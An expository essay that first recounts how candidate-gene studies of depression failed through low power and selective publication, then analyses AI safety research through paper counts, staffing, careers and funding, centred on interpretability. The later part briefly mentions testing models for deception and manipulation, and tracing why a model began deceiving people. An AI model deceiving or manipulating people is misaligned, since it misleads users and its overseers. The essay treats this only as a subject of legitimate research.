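Candidate gene research was a standardized package, like oncogene research. Cancer researchers could test a suspected gene directly in cells, but psychiatrists had no comparable test for human depression, so they depended much more on statistics.

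Researchers also did a great deal of work on SLC6A4 before establishing that it mattered. Some studied how it affects the brain's emotional centres, and others studied how its influence differs between countries. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quoted in The Atlantic, compared this work to "describing the life cycle of unicorns".

About 38% of the depression studies concerned the short and long versions of this one gene. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, but this variety did little to reduce the risk that the studies would fail together, because nearly all of them assumed that a single common variant could have an effect large enough to show up in a small sample. That assumption turned out to be false, and most of the studies failed.

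### How often a "significant" finding is true

In 2018 geneticists published a study of about 480,000 people in which the variant with the strongest signal raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) reports that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect (80% statistical power). The 103 studies of candidate genes and environments that Duncan and Keller reviewed in 2011 had a median sample of 345 people.

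A study of 345 people would get a significant result for the 4.4% effect only about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% for a variant with no effect. About one in five of those significant results would point in the wrong direction, and the rest would overstate the effect, showing an increase in odds of about 35% or more.

Low power is particularly damaging when few of the tested ideas are true. If a fraction π of them are true, power is P and the significance threshold is α, the share of significant findings that are true is

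πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links, of which 50 are real, with a threshold of 0.05:

| Power | Real links found | False alarms | Share of significant findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| 20% | 10 | about 48 | 17% |
| 6% | 3 | about 48 | 6% |

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication helps much more when the studies are large. If researchers repeat every significant test with 80% power, about 93% of the findings that are significant both times are true, compared with 46% at 20% power. The paper cites a survey of gene associations for common diseases, in which only six of the 166 associations studied at least three times had been consistently replicated.

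These calculations assume that each researcher runs one test and reports it whatever the result. Candidate-gene researchers had much more freedom. They could compare people with any short copies to people with none, compare people with two short copies to everyone else, or count the copies. They could measure stress over the past month or over a lifetime. With three ways to group people by genotype, four measures of stress, three measures of depression, and a choice of men, women or both, a researcher has 108 possible analyses. Even five independent tests of a variant with no effect have a 23% chance of giving at least one significant result.

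The choice of scale can also create an apparent interaction between a gene and stress. Suppose 10% of people with neither the variant nor stress become depressed, 15% of those with only the variant, 20% of those with only stress, and 30% of those with both. If we expect the two risks to add, the last group should be at 25%, so the variant seems to make stress more harmful. If we expect them to multiply, the last group should be at 30%, so there is no interaction.

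Selective publication then hid many of the failures. In Duncan and Keller's review, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempted replications were. The replications that found no effect also had larger samples than those that found one, the opposite of what we would expect from a real effect. Overall, 65% of the studies reported positive results. If their power was really about 6% and each had run a single test, authors and journals would have had to publish nearly all the positive results and only about 3% of the negative ones to reach 65%. Some of the excess positive results probably came from flexible analysis.

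Many of the studies also used the same samples. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* (2017) found that about 70% of 315 papers on genes and environments used samples that had appeared in other reports, so counting papers would overestimate the amount of independent evidence.

### Testing 18 genes in 621,214 people

Border and colleagues searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They registered their main analyses in advance and tested the genes in data from 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each analysis. They used eight measures of depression, including diagnosis, severity and number of episodes, and checked for interactions with childhood abuse, trauma in adulthood and socioeconomic deprivation.

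As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. For 16 of the genes, Border and colleagues also tested the most-studied variant. Only one, in the gene COMT, passed their fairly lenient significance threshold of about 0.003. Its effect was so small that an ordinary study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it. With up to eight tests on each of 16 variants, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time if the tests were independent. One gene tested as a whole, DRD2, was strongly associated with depression in the larger sample but not in the other. No interaction with stress passed the threshold.

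The short version of SLC6A4 did no better than the other candidate genes. Childhood trauma raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 66%, so the data could clearly reveal a known cause, but the gene did not detectably change that effect.

Border and colleagues' results rule out effects of the size that candidate-gene papers commonly reported, but not every tiny effect. When they tried to replicate 16 of the best-supported variants from another large study, they succeeded with three, about as many as they expected given the small effects.

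### What defenders have replied

The most serious objection concerns how large studies measure stress. Suzanne Vrshek-Schallhorn, a psychologist, told The Atlantic that the simple yes-or-no questions in Border's data could have hidden a real interaction. Detailed interviews are surely better at distinguishing a minor setback from a disaster. Border and colleagues had anticipated this objection and run simulations in which they replaced half the diagnoses and half the records of trauma with coin tosses. Their study could still almost always detect effects typical of the earlier literature. The simulations address random error well, but they would not cover a questionnaire that missed the relevant kind of stress entirely.

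Some researchers think chronic stress is the relevant kind. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) combined 22 studies of 27,383 people and found that carriers of the short version were more vulnerable to chronic stress but not to acute stress. This is possible, but Border and colleagues found no interaction with childhood abuse or deprivation, both of which often last for years. Dividing an already selective literature into two groups can also easily produce a false pattern.

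Other meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, seem to support the original claim. One from 2018 covered 51,449 people and estimated that the short version multiplied the effect of stress on the odds of depression by 1.18. But combining studies does not remove publication bias, and can make a false finding look more certain. *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues, 2013) set out a better approach, in which many teams would reanalyse their original data according to a common plan. *The serotonin theory of depression* (2022) reports that the main result was an estimate of 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.21. This is consistent with no effect, but it doesn't exclude the earlier estimate of 1.18.

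Another reply, in the letter *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, is that "risk" variants may instead be "plasticity" variants. People who carry them would do worse than others in bad conditions but better in good ones, so the two effects could cancel out on average. Dick and colleagues point out that false positives in small samples usually show this same crossing pattern, so the theory needs better evidence than the pattern itself.

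### Genome-wide studies and a slow correction

Geneticists fixed the problem largely by no longer guessing which genes mattered. As testing became cheaper in the 2000s, they began to run genome-wide association studies, which check hundreds of thousands or millions of variants at once. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, a million independent tests would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists adopted a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, at which a million tests have only about a 5% chance of producing even one.

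The stricter threshold also changed how geneticists organized their work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4.4% effect at this threshold, a study needs about 172,000 people, five times as many as under the old threshold. No ordinary laboratory could recruit that many, so groups pooled their data in large consortia and agreed on common methods. A researcher could no longer produce a publishable finding by choosing a favourite gene and reporting whichever analysis gave the strongest result.

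Early genome-wide studies in psychiatry mostly found nothing, because even they were too small. Larger studies then produced results that other teams could replicate, but these rarely involved the usual candidate genes. Exceptions included a gene that affects how the body processes alcohol and another that affects its response to nicotine. Both had been candidates for addiction, where researchers understood the relevant biology much better than they did for depression.

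The correction was slow. Marcus Munafò, a psychologist who had been impressed by the early work on SLC6A4, told The Atlantic that he and others found no effect in a 2005 study of 100,000 people. Over the next decade, the number of papers on the gene and depression quadrupled. Two meta-analyses in 2009 found no interaction with stress. In 2011, Hewitt wrote in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, published in *Behavior Genetics*, that many findings of the past decade were probably "wrong or misleading". Border's study appeared only in 2019, 23 years after the first report and 14 years after the large negative result.

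Large consortia supplied much of the evidence, but a few persistent critics did a lot of the work. Munafò helped write one of the 2009 meta-analyses and the 2013 protocol. Matthew Keller, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, co-wrote the 2011 review, the 2015 recommendations and the 2019 study. He told The Atlantic that the field had spent hundreds of millions of dollars "studying pure noise", though it is unclear how much of that money would otherwise have gone to better research.

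Border and colleagues accept that the candidate genes were defensible choices in the 1990s, when nobody could afford to test whole genomes. Continuing to rely on small studies after 2005 is much harder to defend. Terrie Moffitt, one of Caspi's co-authors, said in 2019 that other methods had already replaced the approach and that few such studies remained. Border replied that geneticists had mostly abandoned it, but that colleagues in other sciences were still using it and did not know that anyone doubted these genes.

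## What the publication record shows about interpretability

Paper counts can show which approaches researchers chose, but not whether their findings are true. Interpretability has been the largest area of safety research at the main AI conferences in recent years, with roughly 30% of safety papers. The number of interpretability papers has grown enormously since 2020, but at about the same rate as safety research overall, or slightly slower. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, however, surged in 2025.

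### Two counts of conference papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025 to study how safety research treats racial harm, so its figures on interpretability are a by-product. A language model first sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases as possible safety or ethics papers. A second model, given more detailed instructions, checked the 3,172 possible safety papers, confirmed 2,182 as safety papers and assigned each of those to one of 19 areas.

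A separate 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that three of those conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model again read each title and abstract, identified 2,328 safety papers, and sorted them into 17 areas. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026.

| Area | Ten conferences, 2020–25 (Silva) | Three conferences, 2019–26 |
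|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failure) | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| All other areas | 237 (11%) | 267 (11%) |
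| Total | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Interpretability comes first in both columns, but the second column only weakly confirms the first. About 59% of the papers in Silva's collection come from the same three conferences. Both classifications also used DeepSeek language models and very similar lists of areas, so they could easily share mistakes.

### How concentrated safety research is

A standard way to measure concentration is to square each area's share of the papers and add up the results. The sum is 1 if all the papers are in one area and 1/n if they are spread evenly over n areas, so dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized areas that would be just as concentrated. The sum is also the chance that two papers picked at random (with the same paper allowed twice) come from the same area. If every pair of areas is at distance 1, the sum equals one minus the Rao-Stirling index, which Klinger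 and colleagues used for AI as a whole.

Summing the squares of each area's share measures how concentrated the research is. In the three-conference data, interpretability contributes 0.28², or about 0.080, to this sum. Alignment training adds 0.039, adversarial robustness 0.016, red-teaming 0.015, and the other 13 areas 0.014 combined. The total is about 0.164, so research across the 17 areas is about as concentrated as if it were split equally among six. The same calculation on Silva's 19 areas gives 0.204, equivalent to about five equal areas.

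Interpretability supplies about half of the first total, but the rest of safety research is about as concentrated as the whole, because a few other areas also have hundreds of papers while many have fewer than 20. If we remove all 657 interpretability papers and recalculate the shares, the remaining 16 areas are still equivalent to about six equal ones. In Silva's data, removing interpretability raises the equivalent number only from 4.9 to 5.2.

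The measure depends heavily on how the areas are defined. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness overlap, and merging them would lower the three-conference figure from about six areas to five. Interpretability ranges from simple probes to attempts to reverse-engineer whole computations. Splitting it in half would raise the figure to eight, even though no researcher would have changed projects. The measure is more useful for comparing years using the same list of areas than for deciding whether a field is too concentrated.

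It is also a poor measure of portfolio risk. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's data relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and only about 1% studied people. If those metrics poorly predict how models behave in real use, work in many areas could be misleading at once.

### Did interpretability outgrow the rest?

Silva reports the yearly share of safety papers in a group called "interpretability and understanding", which consists almost entirely of interpretability papers. The group accounted for 19 of 34 safety papers (55.9%) in 2020 and 417 of 1,282 (32.5%) in 2025. It grew 22-fold over that period, while the rest of safety research grew 58-fold, from 15 papers to 865.

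A percentage based on 34 papers is unreliable, but the totals also show that the group had 343 of 866 safety papers, or 40%, from 2021 to 2024. The fall from 40% to 33% involves far more papers and is much less likely to be due to chance. Over the same period, language models came into wide use, and researchers wrote many more papers on attacking them, training them to behave safely and adding safeguards.

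Part of the apparent decline in interpretability's share since 2020 comes from Silva's rules about what counts as safety. Silva counts work on adversarial robustness as safety if it concerns language models or AI agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow image classifiers. Much of the robustness work in 2020 was about images, so the rules excluded it and made interpretability's share look larger. The three-conference classification differs from Silva's on which area led when the field was small. In that classification, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023.

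Searches of arXiv offer another comparison. One set of searches covered mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. It did not use "interpretability" alone as a search term, because that returned many general machine learning papers. Another search covered papers matching any of a list of phrases associated with AI safety, with each paper counted once.

| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Ratio |
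|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

(The three-conference classification also has 657 interpretability papers, but that is a total for 2019 to 2026, and the match is a coincidence.)

Over the four years, interpretability papers increased 9.5-fold and safety papers 10.9-fold. The ratio of the two is not a true share, because the interpretability column includes papers that the safety column does not, such as a paper on sparse autoencoders that never mentions safety or alignment. The ratio would also change if researchers in one area became more likely to use the word "safety" in their abstracts, even if nobody's research changed. Such changes in wording could easily explain a difference as small as that between 9.5 and 10.9.

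In the last two rows, safety papers grew faster than interpretability papers from 2023 to 2024 (2.5-fold versus 2.1-fold), but interpretability papers grew faster from 2024 to 2025 (2.6-fold versus 1.7-fold).

Key phrases in conference papers show the same change. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used software to extract key phrases from 80,814 papers at five large conferences. "Mechanistic interpretability" was a key phrase of 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Over the same years, the number of safety papers in Silva's data rose from 160 to 580 to 1,282. Mechanistic interpretability grew more slowly than safety research from 2023 to 2024 (2.1-fold against 3.6-fold) and faster from 2024 to 2025 (3.7-fold against 2.2-fold). Over both years, they grew almost equally (7.7-fold and 8-fold).

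This is the best evidence in the publication record for a bandwagon. The timing also fits, because the first successes with SAEs came in 2023 and newcomers need a year or two to learn a method, get results and publish them. But the evidence covers only one year, and part of the increase may be relabelling. Once the name "mechanistic interpretability" was popular, researchers had a good reason to use it for work they would previously have called "probing" or "analysis". Relabelling would make the mechanistic branch seem to surge while interpretability as a whole grew less. Silva's broader group lost share between 2021–24 and 2025, which is consistent with either relabelling or a real move from older kinds of interpretability to the mechanistic kind.

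### Other topics that grew as fast

Interpretability's growth looks less unusual beside that of other AI topics. Khanbayov and Kurban followed 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, and thirty of them at least tripled in some later year up to 2025. Interpretability was one of the thirty. It grew 4.4-fold, while the total number of papers at the five conferences grew 2.3-fold. Interpretability's share of AI papers therefore rose, partly because the share of safety research as a whole did.

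In 2025 several topics grew even faster than mechanistic interpretability. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 to 216, and papers on AI agents from 12 to 51. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 22 to 97. These topics had little in common with interpretability except that they mostly concerned large language models, which were attracting researchers from across the field.

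Khanbayov and Kurban offer a rough guess that mechanistic interpretability will reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They also tested a rule for spotting topics that were about to surge, but only 27% of the topics it flagged in 2022 later tripled. The rule missed interpretability because the topic was too old to count as new.

Within safety itself, the largest influx may have been into training models from human preferences rather than into interpretability. Papers on this method on arXiv went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase. AI safety researchers helped develop the method, but companies now use it routinely to make chatbots more helpful, so many of the papers have little to do with preventing serious harm. If all of them counted as safety research, though, interpretability would no longer be the field's most popular approach.

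### Who wrote the new papers

Most of the growth in safety papers at the three conferences came from outside the organizations that specialize in AI safety. The three-conference classification includes a search of each safety paper's affiliations and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known connection to at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did, or 16%. The number with no known connection rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the increase in safety papers.

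These figures somewhat understate the role of safety organizations, because the search covered only a chosen list of names and missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%. Even the best-known AI companies contributed to a small share of the papers. Across all years, researchers from Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of the 2,328 papers, those from OpenAI on 74 and those from Anthropic on 51.

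The outsiders may have followed the specialists' example without taking their money. A university student can download an open model and a set of SAEs and finish a paper without dealing with a safety funder. But no one has published a breakdown of these connections by area, so it is unclear whether interpretability depended on outsiders more or less than other safety research did. The figures suggest that safety funders could change their grants considerably without much changing the topics of most conference papers.

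Growth has also varied between countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, tracks AI safety articles in a much larger collection of academic literature. ETO reports that from 2019 to 2024 the yearly number of articles with American authors rose by 66%. The number with Chinese authors rose by 365%, and the number with Indian authors rose by 1,481% from a low base. A funder or company in San Francisco probably had little direct influence on many of these researchers.

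### How the definition changes the count

ETO's data do not depend on the conference classifications, so they provide a check on the growth of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 English-language safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and that the yearly number rose by 312%. Safety was only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing quickly too. These figures confirm a large increase in safety research but do not measure how much of it was interpretability.

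ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions with "minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. That can include making a factory's vision system more reliable, which few people worried about deceptive AI would consider part of their field. The German engineering company Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not. This may be partly because the definition is broad and partly because Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their research on their own websites.

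Another Georgetown study, CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), shows that interpretability was already a recognized part of the field before the excitement over SAEs. It grouped papers by their citations to each other, so it did not rely on a language model to classify papers. The three areas were robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which is research on how to teach a system what people want. CSET called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and did not intend these areas to cover all of it, so the study can't be used to calculate interpretability's share of the field either.

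The effect of definitions is clearest when two classifications cover the same papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broad definition of safety that included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva matched 4,317 of the papers they classified to the ten-conference data. Roytburg and Miller had put 1,882 of these under safety. Silva's model put only 27% of those 1,882 under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

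Roytburg and Miller also had a separate category for explainability, the nearest equivalent to interpretability in their data, with 344 matched papers. If we add these to their safety papers, explainability makes up about 15% of the total, less than half of Silva's 35%. Both figures are reasonable, but the 35% is a share of research on highly capable models and how they might go wrong, while the 15% is a share of nearly all research that could make machine learning more dependable.

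Silva's rules may also favor interpretability over other areas. Research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety research, even if it uses toy models. A paper on how a tiny network adds two numbers could qualify even if its author had no interest in safety. If half of the 761 interpretability papers were like this and we removed them, interpretability would make up 21% of the remaining safety papers, and red-teaming would overtake it with 23%.

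Searches for particular words produce even larger differences. For 2024, the arXiv searches found 257 papers on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods, while Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 at five conferences. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 23 for that year that used the exact term. The same database had 1,963 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence", an older and broader field that includes explaining a single decision to the person it affects. Interpretability can therefore look very small or very large, depending on which count is used.

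### Mistakes and missing work

Language models make mistakes when they sort papers, but probably not enough to change the main results. Silva reclassified a sample of papers with another company's model, and the two models put safety and ethics papers in the same broad group 85% of the time. If the remaining disagreements didn't favor any one group, they would mostly cancel out. Interpretability's 16-point lead in Silva's data would be hard to erase through misclassification, but its 8-point lead in the three-conference data is less secure. Both models could also make the same mistake, especially about whether a paper's real subject is safety, which may not be clear from the abstract.

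A larger problem is that both classifications leave out workshop papers, blog posts, company reports and preprints that no conference has accepted. A great deal of safety research appears only in these forms. AI control, for example, has only nine papers in the three-conference data and two in Silva's, which probably understates how much work people do on it. The classifications also miss some interpretability work, since Anthropic's team publishes long articles on its own site. A complete count could therefore raise or lower interpretability's share. The arXiv searches cover preprints, but they miss blog posts and any preprint that doesn't use the search terms.

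Conference counts also lag behind researchers' decisions. Authors usually submit a paper four to eight months before the conference, after months of work, so the figures for 2025 mostly reflect projects that began in 2024 or early 2025. A laboratory that gave up on SAEs in the spring of 2025 might still have had papers on them at conferences that December.

Finally, paper counts are a poor measure of effort. A student's three-month project counts as much as a year's work by a team of twenty, and papers are easier to produce in some areas than in others. Interpretability offers many doable problems, because a researcher can apply an existing tool to a new model or a new behaviour and write up the result. Someone who spends two years on a theory of agents may publish once. An area with 30% of the papers could therefore have well under 30% of the researchers.

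## Jobs, training and money in interpretability

About a fifth of the people who work full-time on technical AI safety are at organisations that specialise in interpretability, compared with roughly 30% of recent conference papers. The staff figure comes from adding up the entries in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a September 2025 count of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. McAleese found 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, and about 500 more in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Each technical organisation has a single label:

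| Label | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| All other labels | 49 | 8% |

Giving each organisation one label is a crude method. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability, though the company also works on alignment training, oversight and evaluations. It counts all 30 of Google DeepMind's as miscellaneous, though that company has a well-known interpretability team. Removing Anthropic's staff from interpretability would lower its share to 14%, while keeping them and adding all of Google DeepMind's would raise it to 25%. Labels can also go out of date. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory with 15 FTEs under interpretability, agreed in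 November 2026 to do what most people would call evaluation work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation.

Several readers told McAleese that the figures for the big AI companies looked too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. McAleese had looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess, and agreed that the figures might be underestimates. Undercounting would affect the total more than interpretability's share. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had twice as many safety researchers as listed, the total would be 689 and interpretability's share would be between 18% and 24%, depending on what Anthropic's additional researchers worked on.

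### Growth by founding date

McAleese estimates that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, but the true rate was probably higher. The calculation assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This overstates staff numbers in the early years and counts growth only from new organisations. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 FTEs, and doubling in three years would be growth of 26% a year, though part of that increase comes from organisations that the earlier count had missed.

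The ten organisations founded in 2023 had 136 FTEs by 2025, with 100 at three evaluation organisations and 8 at one interpretability organisation. The fifteen founded in 2024 had 83 FTEs, and 57 of them (69%) were at six interpretability organisations. None of the five founded in 2025 specialised in interpretability.

This looks like a brief rush into interpretability after the first successes with SAEs in 2023. But the rush into evaluations a year earlier was larger, and in both cases a single organisation accounts for about half the staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had 50 of the 100 people in evaluations, and Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, had 29 of the 57 in interpretability. The count also shows no new interpretability organisations in 2025, but McAleese published it in September and may have missed very young ones.

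Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that this branch of the field has 30 to 60 FTEs, between a quarter and a half of McAleese's interpretability total. Researchers in this branch use simple tools, such as probes and steering (changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour), on specific safety problems. They judge their progress by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress toward the real goal. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, since some of these people work at Google DeepMind, which McAleese counts elsewhere. Counting authors would overstate the branch's size, since one paper listed under it has 35 authors, many of whom spend most of their time on something else.

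### How a newcomer gets in

Someone who can program can start learning interpretability at home. ARENA, a free course, has exercises that lead from building a small language model to examining its internal workings. TransformerLens, an open-source library, lets a user record or change a model's activations with a few lines of code. Since July 2024, beginners have also been able to use Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind published for its open Gemma models, instead of training their own.

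The hardware is affordable too. Each of a model's parameters usually takes up two bytes of memory, so a good gaming graphics card, which has 24 gigabytes, can hold a model with 2 billion parameters (about 4 gigabytes) or 9 billion (about 18). A model with a trillion parameters would need more than 80 such cards just to load, so newcomers mostly study small models and have to hope that their findings carry over to larger ones.

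A newcomer's first project might be to test whether a small model represents whether it is talking to a child. The newcomer writes 500 prompts, half of them in a child's voice, and records the model's activations on each. They train a probe on 400 prompts and test it on the other 100. This might take a few weeks, and even a poor result would teach them something. First projects this small would be much harder to find in the theory of agents, where a beginner may work for months without knowing whether an idea is any good.

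The next step is often a fellowship. MATS, the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for two to three months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has mentored many of its fellows. Some fellows go on to jobs at AI companies, and others join small non-profits, start doctorates or found their own organisations. McAleese's table lists MATS under miscellaneous research, so its interpretability total leaves out people learning interpretability there.

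Fellowships can help a large subject grow larger, because the number of places a programme can offer in a subject is limited by its number of mentors, and fellows later become mentors. Leaders of safety teams have said in interviews that they are short of people to manage research. Many said they wanted something like 50 more people to run experiments, 10 to manage them, and one or two to come up with new theories. One analyst of the interviews thought each research agenda could take on more than 100 experimenters if it had enough managers. An approach that already has many senior people can therefore take on more newcomers, even if they would do more good elsewhere.

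The interviews support the view that employers hire where they see a need. But they covered safety research in general, so they don't show that interpretability needed people more than other areas did. They also miss promising ideas that nobody has started work on, because those ideas have no vacancies and no team to report a shortage.

### Career incentives

Some AI safety researchers suspect that companies support interpretability because it helps them build better products. They compare interpretability to the space race, which took up 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so scientists who wanted to explore space were also helping to build missiles. Similarly, someone who studies a model's internal workings to make it safe may show engineers where it is inefficient,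 and so help them build more dangerous systems sooner.

Other researchers replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major improvement in what models can do. A company interested only in its products would instead fund work on training models from human preferences, which is far more useful commercially. The comparison with rockets is also shaky, since less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles. One defender of the argument answered that interpretability had influenced the way many engineers think about neural networks, which may have helped them in ways that are hard to trace. That is plausible, but companies rarely pay for benefits that spread to their competitors.

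A better argument is about careers. People who work on interpretability learn to write machine-learning code, run experiments on language models and analyse the results, and AI companies pay very well for those skills. The companies also know how to assess this kind of work, so they are more willing to offer internships and junior posts in it. A young researcher who chooses interpretability therefore has other job options if research doesn't work out.

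Suppose a newcomer has a 20% chance of getting a safety job after training in interpretability and a 40% chance after training in theory. Suppose also that, among those who don't get one, 60% of the interpretability group can find a well-paid machine-learning job, compared with 20% of the theory group. The chance of getting either kind of job is then 68% for interpretability (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) and 52% for theory (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2). A newcomer who cares mostly about safety but also has to pay rent might well choose interpretability, even though theory offers twice the chance of a safety job.

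This argument works even if the companies have no hidden motive. Some people also suggested that companies sponsor junior interpretability posts partly because the recruits might later move to ordinary product work. A sceptic thought this unlikely at Google DeepMind but possible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Both sides were guessing, and nobody gave figures on how many interpretability researchers make this move. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with people who already like machine-learning engineering choosing the part of safety research most like it.

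Career incentives explain why experimental work is more popular than theory, but not why interpretability is more popular than other experimental work. Red-teaming and alignment training teach many of the same skills, and alignment training is closer to what companies sell. Interpretability's advantages seem to be that its projects are well defined, give quick feedback and need little hardware. It is also easy to explain to an academic who has never worried about dangerous AI. Even some people who think the field has too many researchers accept this explanation. They compare choosing interpretability to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and say that the most important problems in controlling very capable AI are vague, slow and miserable to work on.

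Companies' early choices also depended on who happened to work there. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on image networks, was one of Anthropic's founders, so the company had an interpretability programme from the start. A company whose founders had a different background might have invested in something else given the same evidence.

Hiring records could help show whether interpretability has grown more because newcomers prefer it or because employers need more people to do it. If newcomers' preferences drove the growth, interpretability jobs should attract more qualified applicants per vacancy than other safety jobs, and could pay somewhat less. If employers' needs drove it, vacancies should stay open longer and pay should rise to fill them.

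### Grants are a small part of the money

Charities and governments have directly funded little interpretability research. One compilation of individual AI safety grants up to mid-2026 totals $764 million, of which $1.04 million went to interpretability. Evaluations received about $97 million, mostly from governments and nearly all in 2024 and 2025. Another $326 million went to building the field through fellowships, regranting funds and government programmes.

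The $1.04 million in grants understates what interpretability costs. If one FTE costs $300,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads, the 122 FTEs in McAleese's table cost about $37 million a year, and the grants would have covered them for about ten days. The compilation leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research, which must be far more. It also includes $84 million in grants with no specific safety topic, and some of the fellowship money went to training interpretability researchers. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its grants in the compilation would predict, mostly because so much of its funding is left out or not labelled as interpretability.

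The gap does show that private companies have paid for much of the field. Anthropic and Goodfire account for 69 of the 122 FTEs, or 57%, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. Many interpretability jobs therefore depend on a few companies continuing to find the work worthwhile. A foundation that thought the field was too large could do little to shrink it by cutting grants, but it could still fund other approaches.

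Venture capital has only recently become an important source of money. The same compilation lists $268 million of investments in five safety-related start-ups, four of which work on AI security. The fifth, Goodfire, raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors. It raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Together, the two rounds raised almost 200 times as much as all the interpretability grants in the compilation.

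### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire offers customers a platform for examining AI models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. It reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during training. Its other main business is scientific research. It worked with the company Prima Mente to examine a model trained on biological data, and found a new class of possible markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire says it also still funds basic research on how neural networks work.

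Some of this work is useful for both products and safety. Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models along with their training data, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested ways to fix the behaviour while keeping the other benefits of the training. A company could use this method to stop a chatbot from being rude to customers, or to find out why a model had begun deceiving people.

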